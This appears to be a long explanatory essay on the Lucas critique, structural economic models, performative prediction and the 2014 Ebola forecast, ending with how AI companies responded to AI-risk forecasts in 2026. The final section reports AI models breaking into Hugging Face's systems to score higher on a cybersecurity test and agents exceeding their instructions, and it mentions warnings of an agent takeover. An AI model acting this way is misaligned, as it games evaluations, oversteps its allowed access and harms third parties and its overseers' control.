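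Announcements of longer-lasting rate changes produced strange results. The Swedish model forecast a severe contraction when the rate was held 0.25 percentage points higher for nine quarters, but a boom with high inflation when it was held there for ten. Other economists found similar problems. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, cites a calculation with a standard model in which announcing a cut of 4 percentage points for eight quarters immediately raises annual inflation by about 50 percentage points.

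Harrison, an economist at the Bank of England, suspected that announcements of this kind differed too much from a central bank's usual behavior for the models to predict their effects reliably. He applied a version of the modesty test to a model of the American economy and found that many announcements with implausibly large effects failed it. When he allowed only announcements that passed, the effects were much smaller and more plausible, and the interest rate path was often very close to the one he had wanted to study.

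Harrison's test shows which of these forecasts to distrust, but it can't replace them. His model assumes that people expect the same regime to last forever, so it can't predict what they would do if an announcement convinced them that the regime had changed.

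## Can a model be built that survives a change of policy?

To forecast the effects of a policy that isn't modest, an economist needs a model that works out how people would change their behavior in response to the new rule.

Economists built dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models for this purpose. "Dynamic" means that people plan ahead, "stochastic" that random shocks hit the economy, and "general equilibrium" that everyone's plans have to fit together. The economist specifies what households want and what firms can produce, usually assumes rational expectations, and calculates what everyone would do under the current policy rule. To evaluate a different rule, the economist keeps the same preferences and technology, puts in the new rule and repeats the calculation.

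### Solving a small model twice

The example here simplifies a textbook model that McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, use to explain a newer method. It has two equations for behavior. Every quantity is a departure from its normal level, and "expected" refers to the next quarter:

output = expected output − (interest rate − expected inflation)

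inflation = expected inflation + output/3 + cost shock

The first equation describes households, which spend less when borrowing is expensive after allowing for inflation. The second describes firms, which raise prices when demand is strong, when their costs jump, or when they expect other prices to rise. In a full model, the strength of these responses comes from households' preferences and from the difficulty of changing prices. The coefficients here, 1 and 1/3, keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates. The central bank follows a rule:

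interest rate = φ × inflation

Suppose a jump in costs adds 3 points to inflation for a single quarter, and everyone expects the next quarter to be normal. Both expected terms are then zero. If φ is 1.5, output equals −1.5 times inflation. Putting that into the second equation gives inflation = −0.5 × inflation + 3, so inflation is 2 and output falls by 3 percent. If φ is 3, the same steps give inflation of 1.5 and a fall in output of 4.5 percent.

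| | Old rule (φ = 1.5) | New rule (φ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2 | 1.5 |
| Interest rate | 3 | 4.5 |
| Output | −3 | −4.5 |
| Output lost per point of inflation | 1.5 | 3 |

An economist with data only from the old rule would see output fall by 1.5 percent for each point of inflation. If told that the new rule would hold inflation to 1.5 points, the economist would forecast a 2.25 percent fall in output, which is half the true figure. The forecast is wrong because the ratio of output to inflation is a reduced-form relationship that doubles when the rule changes. The model gives the right answer because its two coefficients stay the same.

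### Parameters that should stay fixed

Many modelers have taken that stability for granted. *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Sergi's history of the debate, quotes a 2012 report on the Bank of Israel's model that calls its policy comparisons "immune" to the critique because the model is based on individual decisions. Sergi traces this confidence to the 1980s, when one school of economists held that this guarantees stable parameters. Keynesians replied that only statistical tests could show whether parameters are stable. Lucas and Sargent had themselves written in 1979 that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical question.

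Small forward-looking models had already done badly in Estrella and Fuhrer's tests. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, a 2013 Bank of Spain working paper, Hurtado examined a much larger one, which Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters had published in 2007. It resembles the models that many central banks use. Hurtado estimated it repeatedly on 20-year stretches of American data between 1948 and 2011. The estimated share of capital in production, which should be a fact about technology, ranged from 0.14 to 0.24. The parameter for how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages ranged from 0.34 to 2.30.

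Hurtado then imagined that advisers in the 1970s had this model and updated it every year. With data up to 1967, it implied that an interest rate cut would raise output by about 2.5 percent for each extra point of inflation, on average over three years. The Federal Reserve loosened policy in the early 1970s, and with data up to 1973 the figure was 1.4 percent. A simple Phillips curve fitted to the same period shifted similarly. Advisers with a modern model could have seen an attractive trade-off, tried to use it and watched it shrink, as in the usual account of what happened with the old model.

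Hurtado doesn't show that the change of policy caused the shift, and acknowledges that much else was happening in those years. That uncertainty matters for judging Lucas's theory, but it matters less to an adviser, whose estimate changed just when it needed to stay constant. The modern model also rules out a permanent trade-off from the start, which is an advantage the exercise doesn't measure.

Defenders of DSGE models can reply that drifting parameters reveal a mistake in one model and don't discredit the approach. Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi tested this in 2010 by simulating an economy in which firms decide when to change their prices. They changed its monetary policy roughly as Volcker had, then fitted a model that wrongly treats the timing of price changes as random. The fitted parameters shifted, but choosing monetary policy with the wrong model did households little harm.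 Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide ran a similar test with a model that ignored differences in wealth between households. Its errors were large and could seriously mislead a government about taxes and spending.

The mistake is hard to find. Hurtado made prices almost flexible in one version of the model and replaced rational expectations with backward-looking ones in another, but the drift remained in both. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2007) provides a clue. When the parameters were allowed to change over time, with people in the model aware of it, the price-setting parameters moved with inflation. Firms decide how often to change their prices, so a model that treats this frequency as fixed repeats the error Lucas criticized, this time in a parameter that was meant to be structural.

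### Combining measured responses

McKay and Wolf avoid much of this difficulty by not estimating the deep parameters. They instead use past occasions when a central bank departed from its usual rule.

Suppose that the central bank in the small example has sometimes surprised people with an interest rate one point higher than usual for a quarter. An economist who knows neither of the two behavioral equations finds that each such surprise lowered output by 1 percent and inflation by a third of a point. The economist has also seen that the cost shock, under the old rule, brought an interest rate of 3 and inflation of 2. Under the new rule the rate must be three times inflation. Adding a surprise of size s achieves this when

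3 + s = 3 × (2 − s/3)

which gives s = 1.5. The interest rate is then 4.5, inflation 1.5 and output −4.5, exactly as in the table. The calculation works because households and firms in the model care how high the interest rate is, not whether a rule or a surprise put it there.

If the cost shock lasts two quarters and everyone knows this from the start, people's decisions in the first quarter depend on the interest rate they expect in the second. Solving the model gives first-quarter inflation of 1.75 under the new rule. An economist who has measured only surprises could use the method Sims and Zha proposed in 1995, adding one surprise in each quarter so that the new rule holds in both. This gives first-quarter inflation of 2.33, because people in the first quarter still expect the old rule to apply in the second.

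The remedy is to also measure the effect of announcing this quarter that next quarter's rate will differ from what the rule implies. In the example, an announced rise of one point lowers inflation today by 0.78 points, more than twice the effect of a rise today. With both measurements, the economist can find the mix of surprise and announcement, both made in the first quarter, that makes the new rule hold immediately and leads people to expect it to hold next quarter. The answer is then 1.75.

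McKay and Wolf prove that this works for shocks of any length. The economist has to measure how the shock affects the economy under the old rule, and how output, inflation and the interest rate respond to news about policy at every future date. The economist doesn't need to know the equations for households and firms, or even the old rule.

The proof requires policy to affect people only through the current and expected path of the interest rate. It also requires effects to be proportional, so that a cut twice as large does twice as much, whether the economy is in a boom or a slump. Many DSGE models meet both conditions once economists approximate them with linear equations, as they usually do. These include the Smets–Wouters model, models with rich and poor households, and some in which people don't have rational expectations. If the Phillips curve gets steeper when workers are scarce, as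 some economists concluded after 2021, the second condition fails for large changes.

McKay and Wolf's method does not apply to models in which people learn about the economy from policy itself. Their example is a 1972 model by Lucas, a forerunner of the one in which sellers can't tell general inflation from local demand. Changing the policy rule changes how much people can infer from what they observe, so they interpret the same interest rate differently. The method is also unsuited to policies that change the economy's long-run averages, such as a new inflation target. This excludes a permanent move to higher inflation, the case that made the critique famous. The method also assumes that people understand the new rule from the first day and believe in it.

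### What the data cannot supply

Nobody has measured responses to news about every future date, so McKay and Wolf used two well-known series of interest rate surprises, one short-lived and one more gradual, and looked for the mix that came closest to enforcing each new rule. For a shock to investment, the mix came close to enforcing several rules, including a Taylor rule and a target for total spending in the economy, but not a rule that holds the interest rate constant.

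In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) found that nearly all the surprises economists have identified, even those meant to capture announcements about the future, moved interest rates only briefly. To extend this evidence, they use the measured effects for short-lived changes in rates and DSGE models for lasting ones, but only models that can reproduce the measured effects.

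The structural models hardly changed the answers to two questions: whether the Federal Reserve could have made the postwar economy steadier, and what it would have done in the recession after 2008 if interest rates could have gone far below zero. They mattered more for a third, what it could have done about inflation after the summer of 2021. Forecasts made at the time would have shown high inflation lasting, so the answer depended on the effects of interest rates far in the future, for which there is little evidence. In standard models, a promise of higher rates later would have reduced inflation at once, with little or no short-run loss of output. In a model where firms give less weight to the distant future when they set prices, the promise would have done almost nothing.

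Both kinds of model fit the evidence on short-lived changes equally well, so we can't use that evidence to tell which is right. Including rich and poor households in a model made little difference, although economists have worked hard to model them. How firms form expectations mattered most, and this is also why the models in Harrison's study produced such implausible effects from announcements.

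Caravello and colleagues also have a partial answer to the problem of drifting parameters. Predicting how a change in demand affects a price requires only the slope of the supply curve. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts the effects of interest rates, combined with sound forecasts of the economy, gives valid answers about monetary rules even if the rest of the model is wrong. But this holds only for the questions their theorem covers. If the effects of interest rates change with the regime, as Hurtado's estimates did, a model that matches past effects can also give wrong answers.

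### Can a neural network learn the structure?

A neural network trained on economic data has the problem Lucas originally described, because it learns patterns that held under the policies in its data. In late 2025 the economists Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, could do better. They describe the experiment in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, a post on Gupta's blog.

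Gupta and Imas simulated a model much like the small example above under many combinations of parameters, trained a transformer on the results, and tested it on combinations it had never seen. Over 50 periods, its forecasts of output, inflation and the interest rate nearly matched the true values, though it understated the extremes. A regression on past values, similar to the methods Lucas criticized, had a mean squared error about ten times as large. When they simulated a single shock to the economy, the transformer usually got the direction right at first, but its forecasts then swung back and forth too much. They concluded that such networks weaken the critique in practice but do not eliminate it.

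The test was easier than it looked. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, a macroeconomist who blogs as whymacro pointed out that the transformer received the economy's true parameters and shocks as inputs, which no real forecaster has. The new combinations also came from the same range as those used in training. When the researcher Apoorva Lal moved them further outside that range, the forecasts got worse. Gupta and Imas ran a second version in which the transformer saw only the outcomes, and it still beat a standard statistical filter.

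Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, simulated eight economies, trained several kinds of model on ordinary data from each under a single policy rule, and tested how well they predicted the next quarter in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The models did well on familiar data, but after shocks five times the usual size, their error rose to as much as about 40 times its normal level. The most flexible networks did worst, and a plain linear model often held up better.

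Xu then changed the policy rule. The table shows the transformer's errors, scaled by how much the variables normally vary. In the last column, the transformer had trained on the same amount of data, but the simulated economy had generated that data under a variety of policy rules and with larger shocks.

| Change of policy | Trained on the old rule only | Trained on many rules |
|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
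| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank responds more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two central banks also respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the first four rows, the new policy moves the economy to states the network was not trained on. Cutting the cost of starting a firm, for example, raises the number of firms by about 40 percent. Across the different kinds of model, the broader training usually cut the error in such cases by a factor of 10 to 280. In the last two rows, the new rules make the economy steadier, so it stays within states the network was trained on and there is little error to remove. This pattern fits Hendry's argument that shifts in averages cause the worst forecast failures.

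The "true" economy in Xu's test is a DSGE model, so the data for other policies were certain to be correct. In practice an economist would have to generate those data with a model that might be wrong, and Xu warns that no data could reveal its errors. The policy rules in the test also lay within the range the network had trained on. The result therefore shows that a network can learn from examples of other regimes, but it doesn't establish whether a network can predict the effects of a regime nobody has simulated. Xu hasn't yet checked whether simulated data from a model without economic theory would work as well.

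In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2026) estimated a version of the Smets–Wouters model on American data up to 1959 and used it to generate 10 million quarters of artificial history. They then trained transformers on a mix of 90 percent artificial and 10 percent real data. In tests on data from late 2017 to mid-2025, the transformers matched or beat a standard statistical model at predicting the range in which each of seven variables would fall next quarter. The transformers did worse when the share of artificial data was smaller.

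This is evidence that economic theory can help a network forecast when real data are scarce. It doesn't test the Lucas critique, because the researchers predicted the next quarter under whatever policy was in force and didn't ask what would have happened under another. Whymacro noted that an early version assigned a high probability to extreme deflation just as inflation took off in 2021.

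## When does publishing a forecast change what happens?

When a government changes a rule, people respond to the rule whether or not anyone has forecast the effects. But people can also respond to a forecast when no rule changes. To tell the two apart, one can ask what would have happened if the forecast had stayed secret. Before the Los Angeles freeway closure of 2011, for example, a forecaster with a perfect model of how drivers respond to closures would probably still have overestimated the traffic if the model left out their response to the warnings.

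### Morgenstern's paradox and Merton's bank

Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting, almost fifty years before Lucas's paper. He argued that a forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome. *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019), a blog post that reprints a passage from Walter Friedman's history of American forecasters, quotes Morgenstern's claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the forecaster's position to that of Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who each try to guess what the other will do, knowing the other is guessing too. He used the example again in his 1944 book with John von Neumann, which founded game theory.

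In Morgenstern's argument, the reaction makes the forecast false, but in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) the American sociologist Merton described reactions that make a false forecast true. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He added that whoever made the false prediction will cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the start. This doesn't happen in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

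Merton also described a real case, in which white members of American labor unions kept Black workers out on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Many Black workers who couldn't get union jobs then went to work for employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the belief. In industries where unions had admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared, which data from the unions that excluded them could not have shown.

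### When a correct public forecast exists

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, showed that a public forecast can still come true after people react to it. If Morgenstern had been right, nobody could have published a correct forecast of anything people cared about. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which can't affect events because nobody else sees them.

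Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows once people have reacted. A consistent forecast is one that is still correct after the reaction, so that

R(p) = p

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The theorem guarantees at least one if R is continuous and bounded. R is continuous if a tiny change in the published number never makes the outcome jump, and bounded if the outcome always stays within some fixed range, as a probability does.

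*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), uses a drawing to explain the proof that a forecast can still be correct after people react to it. Suppose the forecast is a risk between 0 and 100 percent. If the forecaster publishes 0, the true risk can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecaster publishes 100, it can't be higher. As the published number rises from 0 to 100, the true risk minus the forecast therefore goes from positive or zero to negative or zero. If this gap changes without jumps, it must be zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct. The argument fails for a quantity without bounds. If sellers always set their price a dollar above the published forecast, no forecast of the price would be right.

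Suppose that the risk of some disaster is 40 percent if nobody reacts, and that each point of published risk makes people careful enough to lower the true risk by half a point. Then the consistent forecast solves

p = 40 − 0.5p

so p is 40/1.5, or about 27 percent. A forecaster who published the private estimate of 40 percent would see the risk fall to 20 percent. A forecaster who didn't know the strength of the reaction could still get to the answer by trial and error if the situation recurred every year. Publishing last year's actual risk each time would give 40, 20, 30, 25, 27.5 and so on, which closes in on 26.7.

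The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but trial and error doesn't always find it. If each published point lowered the risk by 1.5 points, the consistent forecast would be 16 percent. But a forecaster who began at 20 would next publish 10, then 25, then 2.5, and the forecasts would eventually swing between 0 and 40 forever.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses how much the forecaster has to know to calculate the consistent forecast, including how far the public will believe it. If half the people in the example ignored the forecast, each published point would lower the risk by only a quarter of a point, and the consistent forecast would be 32 percent. A forecaster may understand the disaster well and still misjudge the audience, so Grunberg and Modigliani understated the problem when they concluded that the main difficulty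 in social forecasting is getting the private forecast right. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more realistic model of markets a correct public forecast may not exist at all, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

More than one forecast can also be correct once published. Suppose depositors ignore a published failure risk of 2 percent, but nearly all of them withdraw their money if they read that the risk is 98 percent. Either forecast would then be correct, and the forecaster's choice between them decides whether the bank survives. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and those who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to use it are hermits, so they tend to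 defeat a forecast of heavy traffic. Voters can be either. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues used experiments to trace shifts toward the leading party to mental shortcuts and shifts toward the trailing party to concerns about fairness.

### A government that acts at a threshold

The theorem applies only when the reaction is smooth, but many decisions, such as whether to evacuate a town, are all or nothing. Suppose the risk is 40 percent if the government does nothing and 5 percent if it evacuates, and that it evacuates only if the published risk is at least 20 percent. Then no published number is correct, because publishing 20 percent or more lowers the true risk to 5 percent, and publishing less leaves it at 40 percent.

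The problem arises because the government reacts to a forecast that already depends on its reaction. The forecaster can solve this by giving two conditional forecasts, a 40 percent risk if the government doesn't act and a 5 percent risk if it does. Both can be correct because neither depends on what the government decides. The government can then base its decision on the risk it would face by doing nothing. Since 40 percent is above its threshold, it acts, and the forecaster can also correctly say that the overall risk is 5 percent.

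The two forecasts, one with action and one without, have to describe what the action would cause. A forecaster who compared past disaster rates might find that disaster struck evacuated towns more often than others, because governments evacuate when the danger is greatest, and this would make evacuation look harmful. Publication must also affect the outcome only through the government's decision. If residents read "40 percent without action" and leave on their own, the risk without government action is no longer 40 percent.

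Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found another way to deal with thresholds: choosing the forecast partly at random. He proved that a forecaster who can repeatedly publish predictions and observe the results can always find a calibrated rule, even if people's reactions change abruptly. Calibrated means that, for example, the event happens in about 20 percent of the cases given a 20 percent risk.

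For the government above, such a rule could publish 20 percent in four cases out of seven and 19.9 percent in the rest. The government would act when the forecast was 20 percent, and the risk would be 5 percent. It would do nothing when the forecast was 19.9 percent, and the risk would be 40 percent. The average risk would be 20 percent, so the forecasts would look right unless somebody checked the two groups separately. They would also be nearly useless, because the government would needlessly face a 40 percent risk in three cases out of seven. Perdomo draws a similar conclusion from his own examples, in which calibrated forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens.

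### Models that change their own data

Perdomo regards forecasts that affect their targets as the central problem in the Lucas critique. Economists had worked on this problem for decades before machine-learning researchers took it up. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank expects an applicant to default on a loan, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on data that its earlier predictions helped to create.

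Suppose a lender sorts borrowers into two groups. If the lender's model predicted a 50 percent risk of default for everyone, 70 percent of the riskier group and 30 percent of the safer group would default. Each point that a group's forecast rises above 50 percent adds 0.2 points to its default rate, and each point below 50 subtracts 0.2. If the model predicts 70 percent for the riskier group, 74 percent of that group defaults. When the lender retrains the model on the new data, it predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. With repeated retraining, both the forecasts and the default rates settle at 75 percent for the riskier group and 25 percent for the safer one.

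Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this performatively stable, because no other model would have a smaller error on the data that this one produces. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error after allowing for the different data that each model would produce. The lending example fits a formula that Perdomo and colleagues derived for a biased coin, which gives an optimal model that predicts default rates of 83.3 percent and 16.7 percent for the two groups. The actual rates are then 76.7 percent and 23.3 percent, so the prediction is nearly seven points too high for one group and nearly seven points too low for the other. The optimal model's average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it pushes both groups' default rates further from 50 percent and so makes defaults easier to predict. A lender judged only on accuracy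 would therefore gain by driving some risky borrowers into default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", to distinguish it from learning about borrowers as they are.

Retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε (epsilon) measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change. γ (gamma) measures how sharply the error that training minimizes rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β (beta) limits how fast the slope of that error can change when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1 to 0.2.

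The proof requires a finite β, a γ above zero and a small enough ε. For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues gave an example in which it fails and retraining never settles. A threshold violates the limit on ε because a tiny change in the model can shift the data completely. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a later survey, adds that even under good conditions retraining only approaches the stable model, so in practice people stop when the updates become small.

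A stable model can also perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which retraining converges to the model with the largest possible error. Checking a stable model against the data it produces will not reveal the problem, much as the bank's failure seemed to confirm the prediction of Merton's prophet.

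Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can give them a reason to prefer one consistent forecast to another. Most accuracy scores favor confident forecasts that come true, so a forecaster who could make the bank in the earlier example either safe or doomed would score better by confidently forecasting either outcome than by giving a consistent forecast near 50 percent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) looks for arrangements that lead to accurate forecasts without creating this preference. One is a prediction market in which each trader is too small to have much influence on the price, so the price ends up close to a consistent forecast.

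The latest work extends the theory to language models that train on text written by earlier models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates its results on this retraining to earlier results on stability. Researchers have found that models repeatedly trained on generated text can lose some of the variety of the original data.

### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014, as Ebola spread through Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a forecast that became famous for not coming true. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015. They estimated that three of every five cases went unreported, so they multiplied by 2.5 to get 1.4 million. They derived this correction by comparing the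 number of hospital beds in use that their model implied for a single day in August with experts' estimates of the actual number.

Both figures were conditional forecasts that assumed no additional interventions and no changes in community behavior, such as safer burials. Cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. At that rate, they would grow more than a hundredfold in the nearly five months between the last data and the target date.

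The researchers also published forecasts for other conditions. If, by late December, about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or in home or community settings where they were less likely to infect others, the epidemic would be almost over by January 20. If treatment units began expanding on September 23, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178, and starting two months later would lead to 10,184 a day by January 20. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the highest projections would become very unlikely if governments carried out the measures they had just promised. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) called the estimates "a warning and a call to action".

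The table compares the projections, without the correction for unreported cases, with the numbers that the countries reported.

| Place and date | Projected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, September 9, 2014 | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| Sierra Leone, September 13, 2014 | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| Liberia, October 31, 2014 | about 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia and Sierra Leone, January 20, 2015 | about 550,000 | 22,092 on January 25, including Guinea |

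The January count comes from a CDC update, *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015). The three countries had reported 28,610 cases and 11,308 deaths by the end of the epidemic, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* by Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017).

The CDC has claimed credit for the difference. *Ebola in West Africa*, its account of its own role, describes the model as key to making the US and global response faster and larger. Chowell and colleagues criticized the forecasts but thought the alarming early estimates probably prompted a strong international response.

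The timing makes it hard to believe that publishing the projection caused the decline in Liberia. The CDC's December update, *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014), puts the peak in Liberia's new cases in the week of September 14 to 20, before the projection came out. *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, which counts only confirmed cases, puts it two weeks earlier. President Barack Obama had also already pledged $763 million and 3,000 troops, according to International Business Times' report on the projection, *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014). Officials may have seen the model's results before the public did, but publication can't have caused a decline that had already started. In Sierra Leone, cases peaked in November, so the forecast had time to make a difference.

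Treatment did prevent many cases, whatever prompted it. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) reran the CDC's model for Liberia and estimated that treatment units alone prevented 2,244 cases between September 23 and October 31. That is about a seventh of the gap between the projected 23,000 cases and the reported 6,525. For Sierra Leone, *Successful Implementation of a Multicountry Clinical Surveillance and Data Collection System* cites an estimate that treatment beds prevented about 56,600 cases by February 2015. If so, the epidemic there could have been several times larger without the beds, but still far short of half a million cases.

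Much of the remaining gap probably came from the assumption of steady exponential growth. Chowell and colleagues found that local outbreaks usually slowed after a few rounds of infection. This happened even in Guéckédou, the district of Guinea where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale intervention. Ebola spreads mostly within households, and people become more careful as they learn of the danger. The "no change" forecast assumed that governments would not provide more treatment, which they could decide, and that communities would carry on as before while people died around them, which nobody could decide. Its number was probably too high even as a conditional forecast.

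### Judging a forecast that people heeded

Scoring the CDC's projection as a failed prediction of 1.4 million cases would be unfair. The researchers stated their conditions in advance, and the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, said at the time that he expected the response to prevent the worst case. But the low final count isn't evidence that the forecast was right and the response worked, because the count would also have been low if the forecast had been too high from the start.

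Palacio-Vera notes that a false forecast can come true because people believe it, and a correct one can fail for the same reason. The final outcome is therefore often the least useful evidence for judging a forecast. It helps more to check the forecast for the weeks before anyone could react, when the CDC's model was within about 10 percent of the reported numbers. It also helps to put what people actually did into the model and see whether it then gives the right answer, and to compare places that reacted with places that didn't. Meltzer and colleagues had suggested that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

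Anyone who warns of a danger, from an epidemic to the risks of AI, can excuse a wrong forecast by saying that people listened. Suppose the true risk without action is 10 percent, but a forecaster who wants the government to act publishes a risk of 40 percent without action and 5 percent with it. The government acts, nothing happens, and the forecaster takes the credit. Nobody observes what would have happened without action, so no single case can expose the exaggeration.

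A long record of forecasts can show whether a forecaster exaggerates risks. If the government acts only on forecasts of 20 percent or more, events forecast at 15 to 19 percent should happen about 17 percent of the time. If they happen only 4 percent of the time, the forecaster has probably been exaggerating the larger risks as well. This check misses a forecaster who exaggerates only when a decision is at stake, so it works better if the forecaster also has to state beforehand which reactions would lower the risk, by how much and by what date. Others can later check whether those reactions took place in time.

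## How have developers, governments and markets responded to forecasts of AI risk?

Forecasters of AI risk can't yet compare their predictions with a final count, as epidemiologists could after the Ebola epidemic. The outcome many of them fear most, people losing control of AI systems more capable than humans, has not happened. Researchers can check whether anyone changed their behavior after a warning, but the warning may not have caused the change. In 2026 companies and governments were also reacting to accidents, their rivals and an election.

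The best-known accident came in July 2026, when AI models at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Much of what looks like a response to forecasts came after this attack.

### Companies that slowed down

OpenAI stopped training new models after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reports a second pause in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Researchers had predicted this kind of behavior for years, but OpenAI kept training until it occurred.

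Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a better example of a company responding to a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts this with OpenAI's September pause, because Amodei insisted that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision.

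If so, Anthropic acted on a danger it expected. But the July attack had already made such dangers easier to believe in. In a September essay, Amodei cited the attack as a reason to slow down and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Outsiders also can't easily verify the delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without knowing the company's original schedule.

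Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay's effect on AI progress is probably much smaller than its effect on Anthropic's competitive position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. They compare the delay with a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model for research that makes later models more capable.

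| Measure | Median delay until AI can do all AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's researchers keep working while the large training run waits, so the run can use whatever they discover. A waiting period slows the research itself, because researchers can't use their best tool. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring the longer one.

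These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, run by people who want a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks the estimated pretraining delay is slightly too short, but even a delay ten times as long would be about a month at most.

The way a company slows down also affects what others can learn from it. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A rival who sees one six-week delay can't tell whether Anthropic will delay again, or for what reason. A standing waiting period would be closer to a policy regime, which rivals and forecasters could take into account. Lucas preferred announced rules to unexplained decisions for a similar reason.

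### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to take certain steps when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Anthropic's framework, for example, required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In May 2025 the company applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level. In this case a risk forecast clearly changed the safeguards on a release, but it did not change the pace of development.

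Some developers have loosened these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI would have to announce the change. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop development unilaterally if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It would now consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

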